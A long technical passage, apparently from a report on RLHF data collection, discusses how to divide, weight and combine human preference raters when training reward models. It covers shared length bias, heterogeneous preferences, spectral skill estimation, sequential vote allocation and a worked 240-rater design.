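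Even when common pairs link all the raters in a pool, their votes can't reveal the average bias. If every rater's taste for length rose by 1 and the true reward of long answers fell by 1, nobody would vote differently. The designer would need either to get outside evidence, such as votes from a few people known to be unbiased, or to set a target for how often the model gives long answers.

### Estimating bias from real votes

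Ferrara and colleagues applied their method to MultiPref, a public dataset that records who cast each vote. It has 227 raters, and four of them judged each of its 10,461 pairs. Removing ties left about 31,000 votes, an average of 136 per rater. An answer counted as long if it had at least 1.5 times as many words as the other one.

They trained two language models, with half a billion and 8 billion parameters. Ordinary direct preference optimization lengthened the smaller model's answers by 96 tokens (words or parts of words) and the larger model's by 68. Adding the bias terms removed about half of each increase. The method estimated that raters, on average, added 0.7 to 0.8 to the reward of a long answer, enough to make them choose the longer of two equally good answers about two thirds of the time.

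Longer answers are sometimes better, so it is hard to say whether removing half the increase was the right amount. Ferrara and colleagues also checked how well each trained model's implied rewards predicted votes on new pairs. The ordinary small model was 13 points more accurate on pairs that differed in length than on other pairs, which suggests that it relied on length. Adding the bias terms reduced this gap to between 0 and 2 points in the small model, and from about 10 points to between 3 and 5 in the larger one.

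Giving each rater a separate bias term produced nearly the same policy as using a single term for everyone. The policy's input doesn't include who cast each vote, so it can learn only the bias that raters share. The individual estimates are more useful for assigning raters, because a designer could use them to balance the groups.

Nobody knows the true biases of the 227 real people, so the accuracy of their estimates is unknown. Ferrara and colleagues separately simulated 60 raters who favoured answers signed with certain kinds of names. The estimated biases correlated with the true ones at 0.95 or higher. A third of these raters leaned the opposite way on one type of name, and a single shared term predicted their votes no better than chance. The simulated raters' behaviour matched the model's assumptions exactly, so estimates for real people are probably less accurate. Ferrara and colleagues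 recommend treating such estimates as personal data.

In the same test, a method that gives more weight to whichever group the model serves worst removed only 4% to 18% of the planted bias, while the bias terms removed 81% to 95%. Reweighting helps when groups disagree, but most of this bias was shared by all the groups.

### When raters truly disagree

People may want different things from a model, so some differences between raters are not errors. A better assignment or more careful instructions will not make these raters agree. A designer who wants to serve all of them needs to know how strongly each side feels, which vote shares may not show.

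Suppose 60% of votes favour answer A over answer B. In one pool, every rater prefers A with probability 60%. In another, half the raters prefer A with probability 90% and the other half with probability 30%. If each rater votes once and anonymously, the votes look the same in both cases. But under the Bradley-Terry model, the average reward gap between A and B is 0.41 in the first pool and 0.68 in the second.

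Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, prove that if a population contains at least two types of people, no method can use anonymous votes to reliably rank answers by their average reward. They also prove that methods that fit a model by minimizing an average loss, which are very common, cannot reliably estimate how much reward gaps vary between people. More anonymous votes would not help with either task.

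Linking two votes to the same person makes the variation visible, as the repeated pairs in the pilot do. If each rater voted twice on the pair, with each vote an independent draw from that rater's own probabilities, both votes would favour A 36% of the time in the uniform pool and 45% of the time in the divided one. The difference of 9 points is the variance in raters' probabilities. Shirali and colleagues convert it into an approximate variance of the reward gap:

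variance ≈ [P(both votes for A) − P(one vote for A)²] / slope²

The formula uses the slope of the link function at the average gap. In the divided pool this slope is 0.22, so the formula gives a variance of 1.8, while the true value is 2.3. The approximation is rough when people differ this much, but it clearly distinguishes the two pools.

Real raters might remember their first answer and repeat it, which would exaggerate the variation. Shirali and colleagues avoid this by training a model on votes that the same person cast on two different pairs. The model learns to predict joint votes for any two pairs, and they then use its prediction for when both pairs are the same. The designer only has to have each rater judge more than one pair and store a code for each rater with the votes, which can be anonymous.

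Ignoring disagreement can produce a policy that few people want. Shirali and colleagues give an example in which a third of people strongly prefer long summaries, a third strongly prefer short ones, and a third slightly prefer medium ones. The average reward is 1.33 for long and short summaries and 1 for medium ones. Yet a medium summary gets 50.3% of the votes against either alternative, because every vote counts the same however strongly the person feels. Training a model on the pooled votes would therefore favor medium summaries.

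The pooled ranking can also depend on which pairs the designer chooses. Shirali and colleagues estimated rewards from 1,519 questions in Pew Research Center opinion surveys and found that changing how often each answer came up in comparisons could change the ranking for 306 questions, about 20%. So even well-mixed groups may rank the same answers differently if one group sees some answers more often than the other.

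Having every type of person judge every pair does not fully solve the problem. Shirali and colleagues describe a way to train directly on such votes that would find the best policy for the average reward, but it uses only the pairs on which all types agree. They prove that with more than three types, every method of this kind has to discard the other pairs. In a test with three simulated types, their method raised the share of new pairs that a reward model ranked correctly from 89.6% to 93.9%. They kept drawing votes on each pair until all three types agreed, which would be expensive with people. If each type were evenly split on a pair, reaching agreement would take 12 votes on average.

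Their more practical suggestion is to train a reward model for each type, average the models' rewards, and use the result to label pairs for a single policy. This uses all the votes, but the designer has to know who belongs to each type and collect enough votes from each.

### What the raters are for

The right composition also depends on why the designer is asking people. Coyne describes three roles, each of which calls for different groups: extending the designers' judgment, supplying evidence and holding authority.

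When raters are meant to extend the designers' judgment, the designers can select applicants who usually agree with them. Coyne cites OpenAI's InstructGPT project, which tended to reject applicants who agreed with the researchers less than 75% of the time. The remaining raters should be nearly interchangeable, so assigning them to groups at random is enough.

Raters who supply evidence about facts need relevant knowledge, so specialists may have to judge the pairs in their own field. This creates the same confounding as in the cooking and tax example, so the designer should also have all kinds of specialists judge some of the same pairs. Coyne adds that evidence about harm may require a diverse pool, because people in different situations notice different dangers. A small minority can make up a larger share of such a pool than of the population.

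If the evidence is about what a community believes or prefers, the raters should usually be a representative sample of that community. The designer can make every group representative, or form one group per population and weight the results by population size. Removing raters who disagree with the majority would make the sample less representative.

Authority requires a random, representative body whose decisions the designers agree to accept, which Coyne compares to a small legislature. When a designer divides such a body, each group decides alone on its own pairs, so each group should be representative, but small groups often won't be. A random group of 20 has a 36% chance of including nobody from a minority that makes up 5% of the population, compared with less than 1% for a group of 100. Balanced assignment would help, though a minority's only member in a group of 20 will still lose most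 votes.

Coyne argues that designers can't combine authority with extension, because screening raters for agreement with the designers removes the independence that authority requires. But the roles can differ between questions. Coyne recommends judging different qualities separately, with experts checking medication doses, for example, and a representative sample deciding what counts as offensive. A project could therefore divide its raters differently for each question.

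### Pooling everyone or keeping groups apart

The case for pooling raters is strongest when people mostly want the same things. Every vote then helps train one reward model, and small groups benefit from what the model learns from everyone else. A single policy is also easier to test before release. Shirali and colleagues note that a designer may not know who uses the model, and that a common standard of truth or safety may sometimes matter more than individual preferences.

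Defenders of separate groups reply that pooling lets the majority decide. If 70% of the majority and 10% of a minority prefer answer A, and the minority casts 5% of the votes, A gets 67% of the votes overall. The model would learn to give that answer to everyone. With separate reward models, the designer would at least see that the minority disagrees, even if the final policy has to compromise.

Separating the groups leaves each group's model with fewer votes. With 10,000 votes in total, a 5% minority casts 500, and the typical error in its fitted rewards is about 4.5 times what it would be with all 10,000. For a single vote share, a group's own estimate is more accurate than the pool's once the group casts more than about 0.25/δ² votes, where δ is the difference between the group's true share and the pool's. That threshold is 25 votes for a difference of 10 percentage points and 625 for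 a difference of 2 points. Fitting a reward model requires far more votes because it involves estimating many quantities.

Some methods share part of the reward model across groups and keep the rest separate. *SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2025) treats each group's reward as a different mixture of the same few traits. Everyone's votes help identify the traits, and each group's own votes determine its mixture. The paper compares this method with MaxMin-RLHF, an earlier method that trains a separate reward model for each group and then improves the policy for whichever group is worst off.

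They tested both methods on two tasks with simulated groups. In the first, a model continued film reviews. The majority wanted short text, while the minority mainly wanted positive text but also liked it short. In the second, a model solved school maths problems. Both groups gave some weight to correct answers, but the majority mainly wanted brevity and the minority mainly wanted detailed, step-by-step explanations. The table shows the minority's average satisfaction with the final policy.

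| Minority's share | Reviews, separate models | Reviews, shared traits | Maths, separate models | Maths, shared traits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 15% | not reported | not reported | 0.317 | 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.296 | 0.270 |

With the true rewards, the minority's score would have been 0.808 on reviews and 0.415 on maths. Sharing traits helped on reviews whatever the minority's size, but on maths it helped only up to 10%, and the separate models did better at 15% and 20%. This may be because sharing is most useful when a group has little data of its own and wants some of the same things as the majority. On maths, the groups wanted nearly opposite styles.

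The maths results are also erratic. With separate models, the minority's score fell from 0.239 to 0.137 when its share rose from 1% to 5%, even though more data should have helped. The reported margins of error are only 0.002 to 0.004, so they probably leave out random variation between training runs. The exact point at which separate models become better is therefore uncertain.

Mukherjee and colleagues also prove a bound in which every group's error shrinks as the total number of votes grows, even if the group itself casts very few. This seems too optimistic, because one vote isn't enough to determine a group's mixture of traits. Sharing across groups can reduce the number of votes a minority needs to cast, but the minority still needs to cast some.

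Designers who don't know the groups in advance can try to infer them from users' preference labels. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (Kim, Lee et al., 2026) alternates between assigning each user to the reward model that best predicts that user's labels and refitting each model to its assigned users. The refitting also gives a small weight to everyone else's labels, so that a model with only a few users does not overfit their mistakes.

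Kim and colleagues tested this on four simulated robots with 30 scripted users, who each labelled 50 or 100 short clips as good or bad. Different users saw different clips, but all the clips came at random from the same collection, so differences between the clips were unrelated to differences between the users. Dividing the users into three or five groups gave higher satisfaction than either one pooled model or 30 individual models, both on average and among the least satisfied 30% of users. These advantages mostly remained when the researchers altered 16% or 28% of the labels.

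This is good evidence that a few groups can be better than either extreme when each person provides little data, at least with scripted users. The robots could use a different policy for each group, but a language model that has to give everyone the same answer would still need a way to combine the groups' preferences.

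## Combining the groups' answers and detecting a bad split

The designer has to turn the raters' votes into labels that an agent can learn from. The label can be the majority's choice, the share of votes on each side, or a weighted vote that gives reliable raters more influence. The designer can also use the votes to check whether the division into groups is working.

### Majorities, shares and weights

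If five raters split 4–1 in favour of answer A, a soft label records A's share of the votes, 0.8, while a majority label records only that A won. When every pair has the same number of votes, fitting a reward model to soft labels by maximum likelihood gives the same result as fitting it to each vote separately. When the numbers differ, the designer should weight each pair by its number of votes, because otherwise a 4–1 split counts as much as a 40–10 split.

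When two groups judge the same pair, the designer can either add up their votes or average the share of each group that prefers a given option. The two methods can give opposite answers. If 12 of 20 raters in one group prefer A and only 1 of 5 in another does, A has 52% of the votes but an average share of 40%. Adding up the votes makes sense if the groups are random parts of one pool. If they represent different populations, the designer should weight each group's share by the size of the population it represents.

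Weighting individual raters can improve the labels when some are much more accurate than others. If raters make independent errors and the two answers are equally likely to be better, the best weight for a rater who is right with probability q is ln(q / (1 − q)). Three raters who are right 90%, 70% and 60% of the time should get weights of 2.20, 0.85 and 0.41. The two smaller weights add up to less than the largest, so the label always matches the most accurate rater's answer and is right 90% of the time. An unweighted majority vote would be right 83% of the time.

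### Estimating skill from agreement alone

Designers rarely know how accurate their raters are, but they can estimate it from how often the raters agree. Chhan, Novoseller and Lawhern (2024), in *Crowd-PrefRL*, do this with the Spectral Meta-Learner, a method from 2014 that needs no reference answers. It has four steps:

1. Code each vote as +1 for the first answer and −1 for the second.
2. Calculate the covariance between every two raters' votes, which is high if they tend to agree.
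3. Find the lead eigenvector of the table of covariances. This gives one number per rater, chosen so that the products of these numbers match the covariances as closely as possible.
4. Use the numbers as weights, add up the weighted votes on each pair, and choose the side with the larger total.

The method works because, when errors are independent, two raters can agree more often than chance only by both tracking the right answer. *StackingNet* (2026), a paper on combining the outputs of AI models, gives the formula. If each answer is equally likely to be better, it reduces to

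covariance of raters i and j = (2q_i − 1) × (2q_j − 1)

For the three raters above, the values of 2q − 1 are 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2. The first and second raters therefore have a covariance of 0.32, the first and third 0.16, and the second and third 0.08. A designer who sees only these covariances can calculate 0.32 × 0.16 / 0.08 = 0.64, which is the square of the first rater's value. The square root is 0.8, so the first rater is right 90% of the time.

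The square root could also be −0.8, which would mean the rater is right only 10% of the time. Both solutions fit the votes equally well, so the designer has to assume most raters are right more often than wrong.

### Tests on simulated crowds

Chhan and colleagues tested the method on a simulated walking robot, using 100 random crowds of 7 users, 100 of 11 and 100 of 15. The users differed in how much they favoured the end of a clip, how closely they followed the true reward, and how often they made accidental mistakes. Most had error rates between 15% and 40%.

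The weighted labels had fewer errors than majority labels in about 90% of the crowds. The improvement was between 0 and 4 percentage points in most crowds and was larger when the users differed more in accuracy. The weighted labels also beat the most accurate member "in nearly all cases", although Chhan and colleagues give no percentage. This is less impressive than it sounds, because a simple majority can often beat the most accurate member too. If seven raters are each right 72.5% of the time and err independently, their majority is right 90% of the time, more often than a single rater who is right 85% of the time.

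Better labels seemed to produce better policies. Chhan and colleagues trained three simulated robots on labels from each of two crowds of 15 raters. In one crowd, weighting reduced label errors by about 4 points, and all three robots earned higher returns than with majority labels. In the other, weighting barely changed the labels and raised returns only a little. For each result, the researchers did ten runs, dropped the two best and the two worst, and averaged the rest. This is fairly weak evidence of how much returns improve, because there was only one crowd of each kind.

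### Why small groups weaken the estimate

Each rater's estimated skill depends on comparisons with the other members of the group, so small groups give noisier estimates. The table shows the typical error when every rater is right 72.5% of the time and the group judges 100 pairs, the number in one session of the walking task.

| Raters in the group | Typical error in a rater's estimated accuracy (percentage points) |
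|---|---|
| 3 | 8.9 |
| 7 | 5.9 |
| 15 | 5.1 |
| Unlimited | 4.5 |

If raters' true accuracies are spread evenly from 60% to 85%, they typically differ from the average by about 7 points. With three raters, the error in the estimates is larger than these differences, so simple majority voting is safer. Seven raters do nearly as well as 15, which fits Chhan and colleagues' finding that the gains were similar at all three crowd sizes. Judging more pairs also reduces the error, which falls to 2.8 points for three raters with 1,000 pairs.

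Small groups also distort the weights, and adding more pairs does not correct this. The formula for covariance applies only to two different raters, but the table of covariances also contains each rater's covariance with themselves, which is about 1 whatever their skill. These entries make up a seventh of the table for seven raters and a fifteenth for 15. If accuracies range evenly from 60% to 85%, the best rater should get 3.5 times the weight of the worst, but gets only 2.6 times in a group of seven and 3.1 times in a group of 15. The designer can avoid this distortion by fitting only the covariances between different raters.

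Splitting a pool of 15 raters into five groups of three would make skill weighting much less useful. Chhan and colleagues' version also requires every rater to label every pair, so the designer can compare raters across groups only if the groups label enough of the same pairs.

### When agreement is not skill

Like the Dawid-Skene method, the Spectral Meta-Learner assumes that raters' errors are independent. If several raters share a bias toward long answers, they will agree with each other unusually often, and the method will therefore overestimate their skill. It will then give them more weight and may produce worse labels than a simple majority vote.

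Raters who want something different from the majority can also get low or negative weights. Chhan and colleagues simulated this with a hopping robot and 15 users, of whom 11 wanted it to move fast and four wanted it to jump high. Early in training, a cutoff weight of about zero separated the two groups. The method treats a negatively weighted rater's vote for a clip as evidence against that clip. Negative weights are useful for detecting sabotage, but they are a bad way to treat people who are supposed to represent the public.

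The weights can instead help the designer find such minorities. In a test with 150 users, 40 of whom wanted high jumps, a clustering program separated the groups fairly reliably using only their weights. The method then produced labels for each group separately, with errors of about 1% for the minority and 0% for the majority. Later in training, the clips that were best for speed were also best for height, so the groups voted alike and the program found only one cluster. A designer should look for minorities throughout training, because users who agree on the current clips may still want different things.

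### Combining models instead of votes

Raters don't need to judge the same pairs if the designer trains a model of each rater and combines the models. *Pref-GUIDE* (Ji and Chen, 2025) used feedback from 50 people who each watched an agent learn three visual tasks: bowling, finding treasure, and hide and seek. Each person rated the agent continuously for five minutes on bowling and ten minutes on each of the other tasks.

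The same behaviour often got very different ratings at different times, probably because people expected more as the agent improved. Ji and Chen therefore compared only ratings from the same five-second window. Each window contained ten short clips, which gave 45 pairs. If the ratings of two clips differed by less than 5% of the scale, the program treated them as equal. It then trained a separate reward model on each person's pairs.

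All 50 models then labeled pairs from everyone's sessions, and the program trained a final reward model on the average of their labels. These soft labels led to better policies than binary majority labels on all three tasks. Training one model on everybody's original data worked better than the soft labels on bowling but worse on the other two tasks. Ji and Chen attribute the worse results to people giving conflicting labels to similar clips.

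Combining the models also made it less important to select good raters. Policies trained this way did about as well with all 50 people as with the 15 who had scored highest on cognitive tests. The models of the 15 lowest scorers supplied about 30% of the votes on the winning side, in line with their share of the group. This suggests that weighting votes by test score would not have helped much.

Fifty model votes on a pair are not equivalent to fifty human votes, because each model predicts how its rater would have judged clips the rater never saw, and models with the same design may make the same mistakes. If a group has judged only recipes, its model's votes on tax answers are extrapolations. Having people in every group judge a few of the same pairs would show whether such extrapolations are accurate.

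### Adding votes only where they are needed

With sequential allocation, the designer collects a few votes on each pair and adds more only if the result is close. For example, a designer could use this rule:

- Collect three votes on every pair, and stop if they are unanimous.
- Otherwise, add two votes at a time until one side leads by three votes or the pair has nine votes.
- Label the pair with the majority's choice.

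The table compares this rule with always collecting five votes. It assumes that raters err independently.

| Chance that a rater picks the better answer | Average votes under the rule | Correct labels under the rule | Correct labels with five votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52.5% | 6.5 | 56% | 55% |
| 73% | 5.3 | 93% | 88% |
| 95% | 3.3 | over 99.9% | 99.9% |

If the pairs are divided equally among the three kinds, both designs use five votes per pair on average, and the rule raises the share of correct labels from 81% to 83%. The improvement is small because the rule uses the most votes on nearly tied pairs, where extra votes help least. The nine-vote maximum limits this waste.

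Stopping early also introduces optional-stopping bias. Votes that happen to be one-sided end the process before later votes can balance them, so the final shares are too extreme on average. Under this rule, pairs with a true share of 73% end with an average share of 79%, which corresponds to a reward gap of 1.35 instead of 1. The bias would affect a zeroth-order method that inverts vote shares even more, because 41% of these pairs would stop with a unanimous vote.

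The designer can avoid this bias in a reward model by fitting the model to every vote by maximum likelihood, because the likelihood does not depend on why voting stopped. But close pairs get more votes, so using every vote gives them more influence, which distorts an estimate of the average win rate. Suppose the newer policy wins 95% of votes on half the pairs and 52.5% on the other half. Its true average is 74%, but adding up all the votes collected under the rule would give 67%. Using only the first three votes on each pair gives the right average, because every pair has at least three.

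A close vote doesn't always mean more votes would be useful. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) chooses pairs by information gain, which measures how much a vote is expected to narrow down the possible reward models. If half of the plausible models give answer A a 90% chance of winning and the other half give it 10%, a vote provides about 0.53 bits of information. If they all give it 50%, a vote provides none because it can't distinguish the models.

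Language models can also help decide where to use human votes. In *RLTHF*, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) had a language model label every pair, then trained a reward model on those labels. The labels most likely to be wrong were those that the reward model's scores contradicted or barely supported. They reversed the most strongly contradicted labels, sent other doubtful pairs to people, and repeated the process with the corrected data.

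On two public datasets, this matched the accuracy of full human labelling with 6% to 7% of the human labels. The main risk is that the language model makes the same mistake consistently, since the reward model would learn the mistake and treat those labels as reliable. Xu and colleagues check for this by showing people a small sample of the confident labels, less than 0.1% of the data. A designer who suspects a specific shared bias should probably check a larger sample.

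### Choosing pairs and raters together

A designer can also choose which rater should judge each pair. *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2024) describes a method that estimates how much information every combination of pair and rater would add about the reward. It picks the most informative one, collects the vote and updates the reward model before choosing again.

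In this method, each rater has a rationality, β, for each topic. It multiplies the reward gap, so a rater with a high β notices small differences in quality. The information from one vote is proportional to

β² × p(1 − p)

where p is the chance that this rater picks the better answer. On a close pair with a gap of 0.5, a rater with a β of 2 provides 3.3 times as much information as one with a β of 1. But if the gap is 3, the rater with a β of 1 provides 4.6 times as much. The more rational rater almost always picks the better answer on that pair, which does not show whether the gap is 3 or 5. The less rational rater sometimes makes a mistake, and the frequency of those mistakes helps reveal the size of the gap. For any given pair, the most informative rater is one who would pick the better answer about 92% of the time.

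Liu and colleagues tested the method in a simulation with 20 raters, 10,000 candidate pairs and 1,000 votes. The average error in the reward parameters was 1.25 when the method chose both pairs and raters, 1.48 when it chose only pairs, 2.16 when it chose only raters, and 3.30 when both were chosen at random. Choosing 100 combinations of pair and rater at a time, so that many raters could work in parallel, raised the error only from 1.25 to 1.35.

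The gains were much smaller on the public dataset PRISM. The researchers trained reward models on 5,000 votes and used them to pick the best of two to four answers to each question. When the method selected votes 50 at a time, the chosen answers had an average human score of 69.7 out of 100, compared with 68.7 for random selection. Choosing only pairs gave 68.4, slightly worse than random. Each conversation had only one rater, so it is impossible to tell from the data how another person would have voted on the same pair.

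The method also assumes that everyone has the same underlying preferences and differs only in rationality, so it would treat someone with unusual tastes as careless. If it repeatedly sends one topic to the same few people, it will again confuse differences between topics with differences between raters, so the designer should assign some of the votes at random.

### Signs of a bad split

The following signs can help a designer find out what is wrong with a division of raters.

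| Sign | Likely cause | Test | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast early progress that levels off at a low return | Too few votes per pair | Continue from the same policy with more votes per pair and the same step size | Merge groups, or use a learning rule that needs fewer votes |
| Large swings in return between rounds | Noisy updates | Estimate the same update twice with new pairs | Collect more pairs per round or take smaller steps |
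| Groups disagree on common pairs | Group bias | Compare the difference with differences between randomly shuffled groups | Align instructions and rebalance the groups, or weight them if they represent different populations |
| High agreement but poor accuracy on held-out pairs | Shared error | Compare the votes with reference answers from outside the pool | Change the instructions or recruit different raters |
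| Raters are idle between rounds | Too few pairs in flight | Measure how long raters wait for new pairs | Prepare more pairs in advance or use larger rounds |

The first sign appeared in the grid-world experiment with 25 learners. Large steps could also have caused it, so the designer should try smaller steps before merging groups.

To test for noisy updates, the designer can keep the policy and the perturbation fixed and collect a second set of votes on new pairs. If each estimate has an 80% chance of pointing in the right direction, the two estimates will agree 68% of the time. Agreement close to 50% means the updates are mostly noise. If the estimates nearly always agree but returns still swing, the steps may be too large, or the designer may be measuring returns on too few trajectories.

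Even randomly assigned groups will disagree somewhat on common pairs. To test whether two groups differ more than that, the designer can square the difference between their vote shares on each common pair and add up the squares. Squaring keeps opposite disagreements from cancelling out, as when one group prefers short recipes and the other prefers short tax answers. The designer then shuffles the raters into new groups of the same sizes 1,000 times and recalculates the total each time. If the real total is larger than 950 of the shuffled totals, the disagreement is probably not due to chance.

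Testing the reward model on held-out answers from the same raters will not reveal an error those raters share, because a model that has learned the error will predict their new votes well. If the model predicts even those votes poorly, and the raters usually agree with each other, the problem is more likely to be the model itself or too few training pairs.

To keep raters busy, the designer needs enough pairs waiting to last while the policy is updated and new pairs are produced. For example, 40 raters who each take 25 seconds per vote cast 96 votes a minute. If an update takes ten minutes, the raters can cast 960 votes in that time, which is enough for 192 pairs with five votes each. For a zeroth-order method, these extra pairs should compare policies that the learner still plans to use.

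## A worked design for a pool of 240 raters

This example uses an invented pool of 240 raters who each make 50 comparisons a day for ten days, which gives 12,000 votes a day and 120,000 in total. The designer uses 2,000 votes for a pilot, with ten votes on each of 200 pairs, which leaves 118,000.

Real pools are often much smaller. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a paper on training reward models, reports fewer than 20 trained annotators producing 2,000 to 3,000 annotations a week. They took between ten seconds and five minutes to compare each pair, so 50 comparisons could take anywhere from eight minutes to over four hours of a rater's day. *Balancing the Budget* (2025) cites a human annotation price of $0.67 a vote, and at that price the whole example would cost about $80,000.

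### First design: a reward model

Suppose that two raters agree 60% of the time in the pilot, so the variance between votes on the same pair is four times the variance between pairs. Suppose also that producing a pair costs half as much as collecting a vote. The two-stage formula then gives √(0.5 × 4), or about 1.4, as the best number of votes per pair (M).

Among whole numbers of votes per pair, one and two are exactly equally good for the same money. Raters' time is a tighter limit than money here, which favours one vote. With a total of 118,000 votes, the typical error in an estimated average is 9% lower with one vote per pair than with two, but the designer has to produce twice as many pairs.

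Single votes would not show whether agreement was falling during the project, so the designer gives 5% of the pairs five votes each.

| Type of pair | Pairs | Votes per pair | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93,420 | 1 | 93,420 |
| Monitoring | 4,916 | 5 | 24,580 |
| Total | 98,336 | 1.2 on average | 118,000 |

Monitoring reduces the number of pairs by nearly 20,000 and raises the typical error in an average by about 8%, but it gives the designer about 500 monitored pairs a day, enough to measure daily agreement to within about 1 percentage point. A drop from 60% to 55% would be obvious the same day. Each rater casts about 102 votes on monitored pairs over the project, which by Liu and colleagues' estimate is barely enough to judge individual raters.

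Other projects have reached similar answers. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) describes a crowdsourced study of how accurately written explanations describe what individual neurons in a network respond to. Before the main study, the researchers plotted expected error against cost for different numbers of raters. Two raters per input were best for one method of combining ratings and one rater was best for another, so they chose two raters per input and 90 inputs per neuron. In *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026), spreading labels over more items worked better in all 15 settings of a fixed-budget simulation, significantly so in 14. A second label on the same item still helped predict the rest of the panel's answers, but a third helped only about a third as much as the second.

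The first design barely changes when its inputs do.

| Change to the inputs | Best M from the formula | Whole votes per pair | Pairs before monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.41 | 1 or 2 | 118,000 or 59,000 |
| Raters agree 67% of the time | 1.00 | 1 | 118,000 |
| Raters agree 55% of the time | 2.12 | 2 | 59,000 |
| A pair costs 0.7% as much as a vote | 0.17 | 1 | 118,000 |
| A pair costs four times as much as a vote | 4.00 | 4 | 29,500 |

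The 0.7% is realistic for machine-written answers. In *Balancing the Budget*, each answer from a language model cost $0.0023, so two cost about half a cent. A pair that costs half as much as a vote probably needs a person to write the prompt.

Covering 98,000 pairs helps only if the pairs are worth judging. In an experiment for *Skywork-Reward-V2*, adding 12 million uncurated preference pairs to a starting set produced almost no improvement, while adding curated pairs produced steady gains.

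### Second design: a majority vote for each update

Now suppose the same pool guides a zeroth-order learner that uses only the majority's choice, as in Wang and colleagues' method. The designer wants each group's majority to choose the better item 90% of the time. On average, 65% of raters prefer the better item.

If raters err independently, the majority-vote formula gives an accuracy of 88.7% for a group of 15 and 90.1% for a group of 17. The 240 raters make 14 groups of 17, with two left over. Each group judges 50 pairs a day, for a total of 700.

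If there is even a small correlation between raters' errors (rho = 0.05), a group of 17 has only 9.4 effective votes, and its majority is right about 83% of the time. To get 17 effective votes, a group needs 108 raters. The pool then has room for two groups, which together judge 100 pairs a day.

| Rho | Accuracy of a group of 17 | Raters needed for 17 effective votes | Groups | Pairs per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
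| 0 | 90% | 17 | 14 | 700 |
| 0.01 | 88% | 21 | 11 | 550 |
| 0.02 | 87% | 26 | 9 | 450 |
| 0.03 | 86% | 34 | 7 | 350 |
| 0.04 | 84% | 51 | 4 | 200 |
| 0.05 | 83% | 108 | 2 | 100 |
| 0.06 | 82% | no number is enough | – | – |

Effective votes never exceed 1/rho, so if rho is above 1/17, or about 0.059, no group of any size can provide 17 effective votes. The limit for this pool is slightly lower, at about 0.055, above which even a single group of all 240 raters provides fewer than 17.

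Planners of medical trials face the same problem when they recruit patients in clusters, such as clinics. *Sample size determination for external pilot cluster randomised trials* gives an example with 14 clusters and a maximum error of 10 percentage points. Each cluster needs 51 patients if the correlation within clusters is 0.10, but no cluster size is large enough if the correlation is 0.15.

A rho below 0.059 may be hard to achieve, because Kohli's data imply values of roughly 0.08 to 0.16 for people. At those values, an unlimited number of raters who are each right 65% of the time would reach only about 79% to 87% accuracy.

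### How far to trust the effective votes

Effective votes predict majority accuracy only approximately. The formula matches the variance of the vote share, as *Odds Law* (2026) explains, but a majority's accuracy depends on how often that share falls below one half. Braha and de Aguiar (2026), in *Majority Correctness in Social Networks*, cite Kaniovski's 2010 result that groups with the same individual accuracy and the same correlation between pairs of voters can have very different majority accuracies.

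The example shows how different they can be. In every row below, raters are right 65% of the time on average and rho is 0.05.

| Assumption about the shared error | Accuracy of a group of 17 | Raters needed for 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Effective-vote approximation | 83% | 108 |
| The share of raters who are right varies smoothly between pairs | 83% | about 170 |
| All raters copy one answer on 5% of pairs | 89% | 21 |
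| Raters are slightly misled on 31% of pairs | 82% | no number is enough |

The second row models the share of raters who are right on each pair with a beta distribution, as *Generalizing Condorcet's Jury Theorem to Social Networks* (2025) does for voters who influence each other. Under this model, a group of 108 is right 89.4% of the time, just short of the target, and even an infinite group would be right only 91% of the time.

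The copying row follows an idea in *The Phases of Hierarchy* (McCaul, 2026), where all members of a population sometimes respond to the same input. On 5% of pairs, the whole group is only as accurate as one rater, but on the rest its members err independently. Larger groups therefore continue to help, and 21 raters are enough.

In the last row, 49% of raters choose the better item on the misleading pairs and 72% choose it on the others. A very large group would get nearly all the misleading pairs wrong, so its accuracy would approach 69%. A group of 17 would do better because it sometimes gets those pairs right by luck.

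The designer can tell these cases apart from the distribution of votes in the pilot. Copying produces too many unanimous pairs, while mild misleading produces many near-even splits where the wrong answer leads slightly. With ten votes per pair, copying is easier to recognize than mild misleading.

### Where to spend the pilot

Each row of the table shows how the second design responds when one of its other inputs changes and the rest stay the same.

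| Change to the inputs | Raters per group if rho is 0 | Pairs per day | Raters per group if rho is 0.05 | Pairs per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 700 | 108 | 100 |
| 60% of raters prefer the better item | 41 | 250 | no number is enough | – |
| 70% prefer it | 9 | 1,300 | 16 | 750 |
| 75% prefer it | 7 | 1,700 | 11 | 1,050 |
| The target is 85% | 11 | 1,050 | 24 | 500 |
| The target is 95% | 29 | 400 | no number is enough | – |
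| The pool has 480 raters | 17 | 1,400 | 108 | 200 |

Doubling the pool only doubles the number of pairs, but raising the share of raters who prefer the better item from 65% to 70% multiplies that number by more than seven when rho is 0.05.

The 2,000-vote pilot is large enough for the reward model. If the true agreement rate is 60%, the pilot's estimate will usually lie between about 58% and 62%, which puts the best M between 1.2 and 1.7. The designer would choose one or two votes per pair for any value in that range.

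For the majority vote, rho deserves most of the effort, and 2,000 votes are not enough to measure it. Mondal, Vanbelle and colleagues (2024), in *Review of sample size determination methods for the intraclass correlation coefficient*, found three approaches to planning such a measurement, all of which use the confidence interval for the correlation. With N pairs and M votes on each, a common approximation for the margin on either side of the estimate is

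1.96 × (1 − rho) × (1 + (M − 1) rho) × √(2 / (M(M − 1)(N − 1)))

With 200 pairs, ten votes on each and a rho of 0.05, the margin is 0.028, so the designer would know only that rho is probably between 0.02 and 0.08. Groups of 26 are enough at the lower end of that range, but no group is large enough at the upper end. Reducing the margin to 0.01 would take about 1,600 pairs, or 16,000 votes, which is more than an eighth of the budget.

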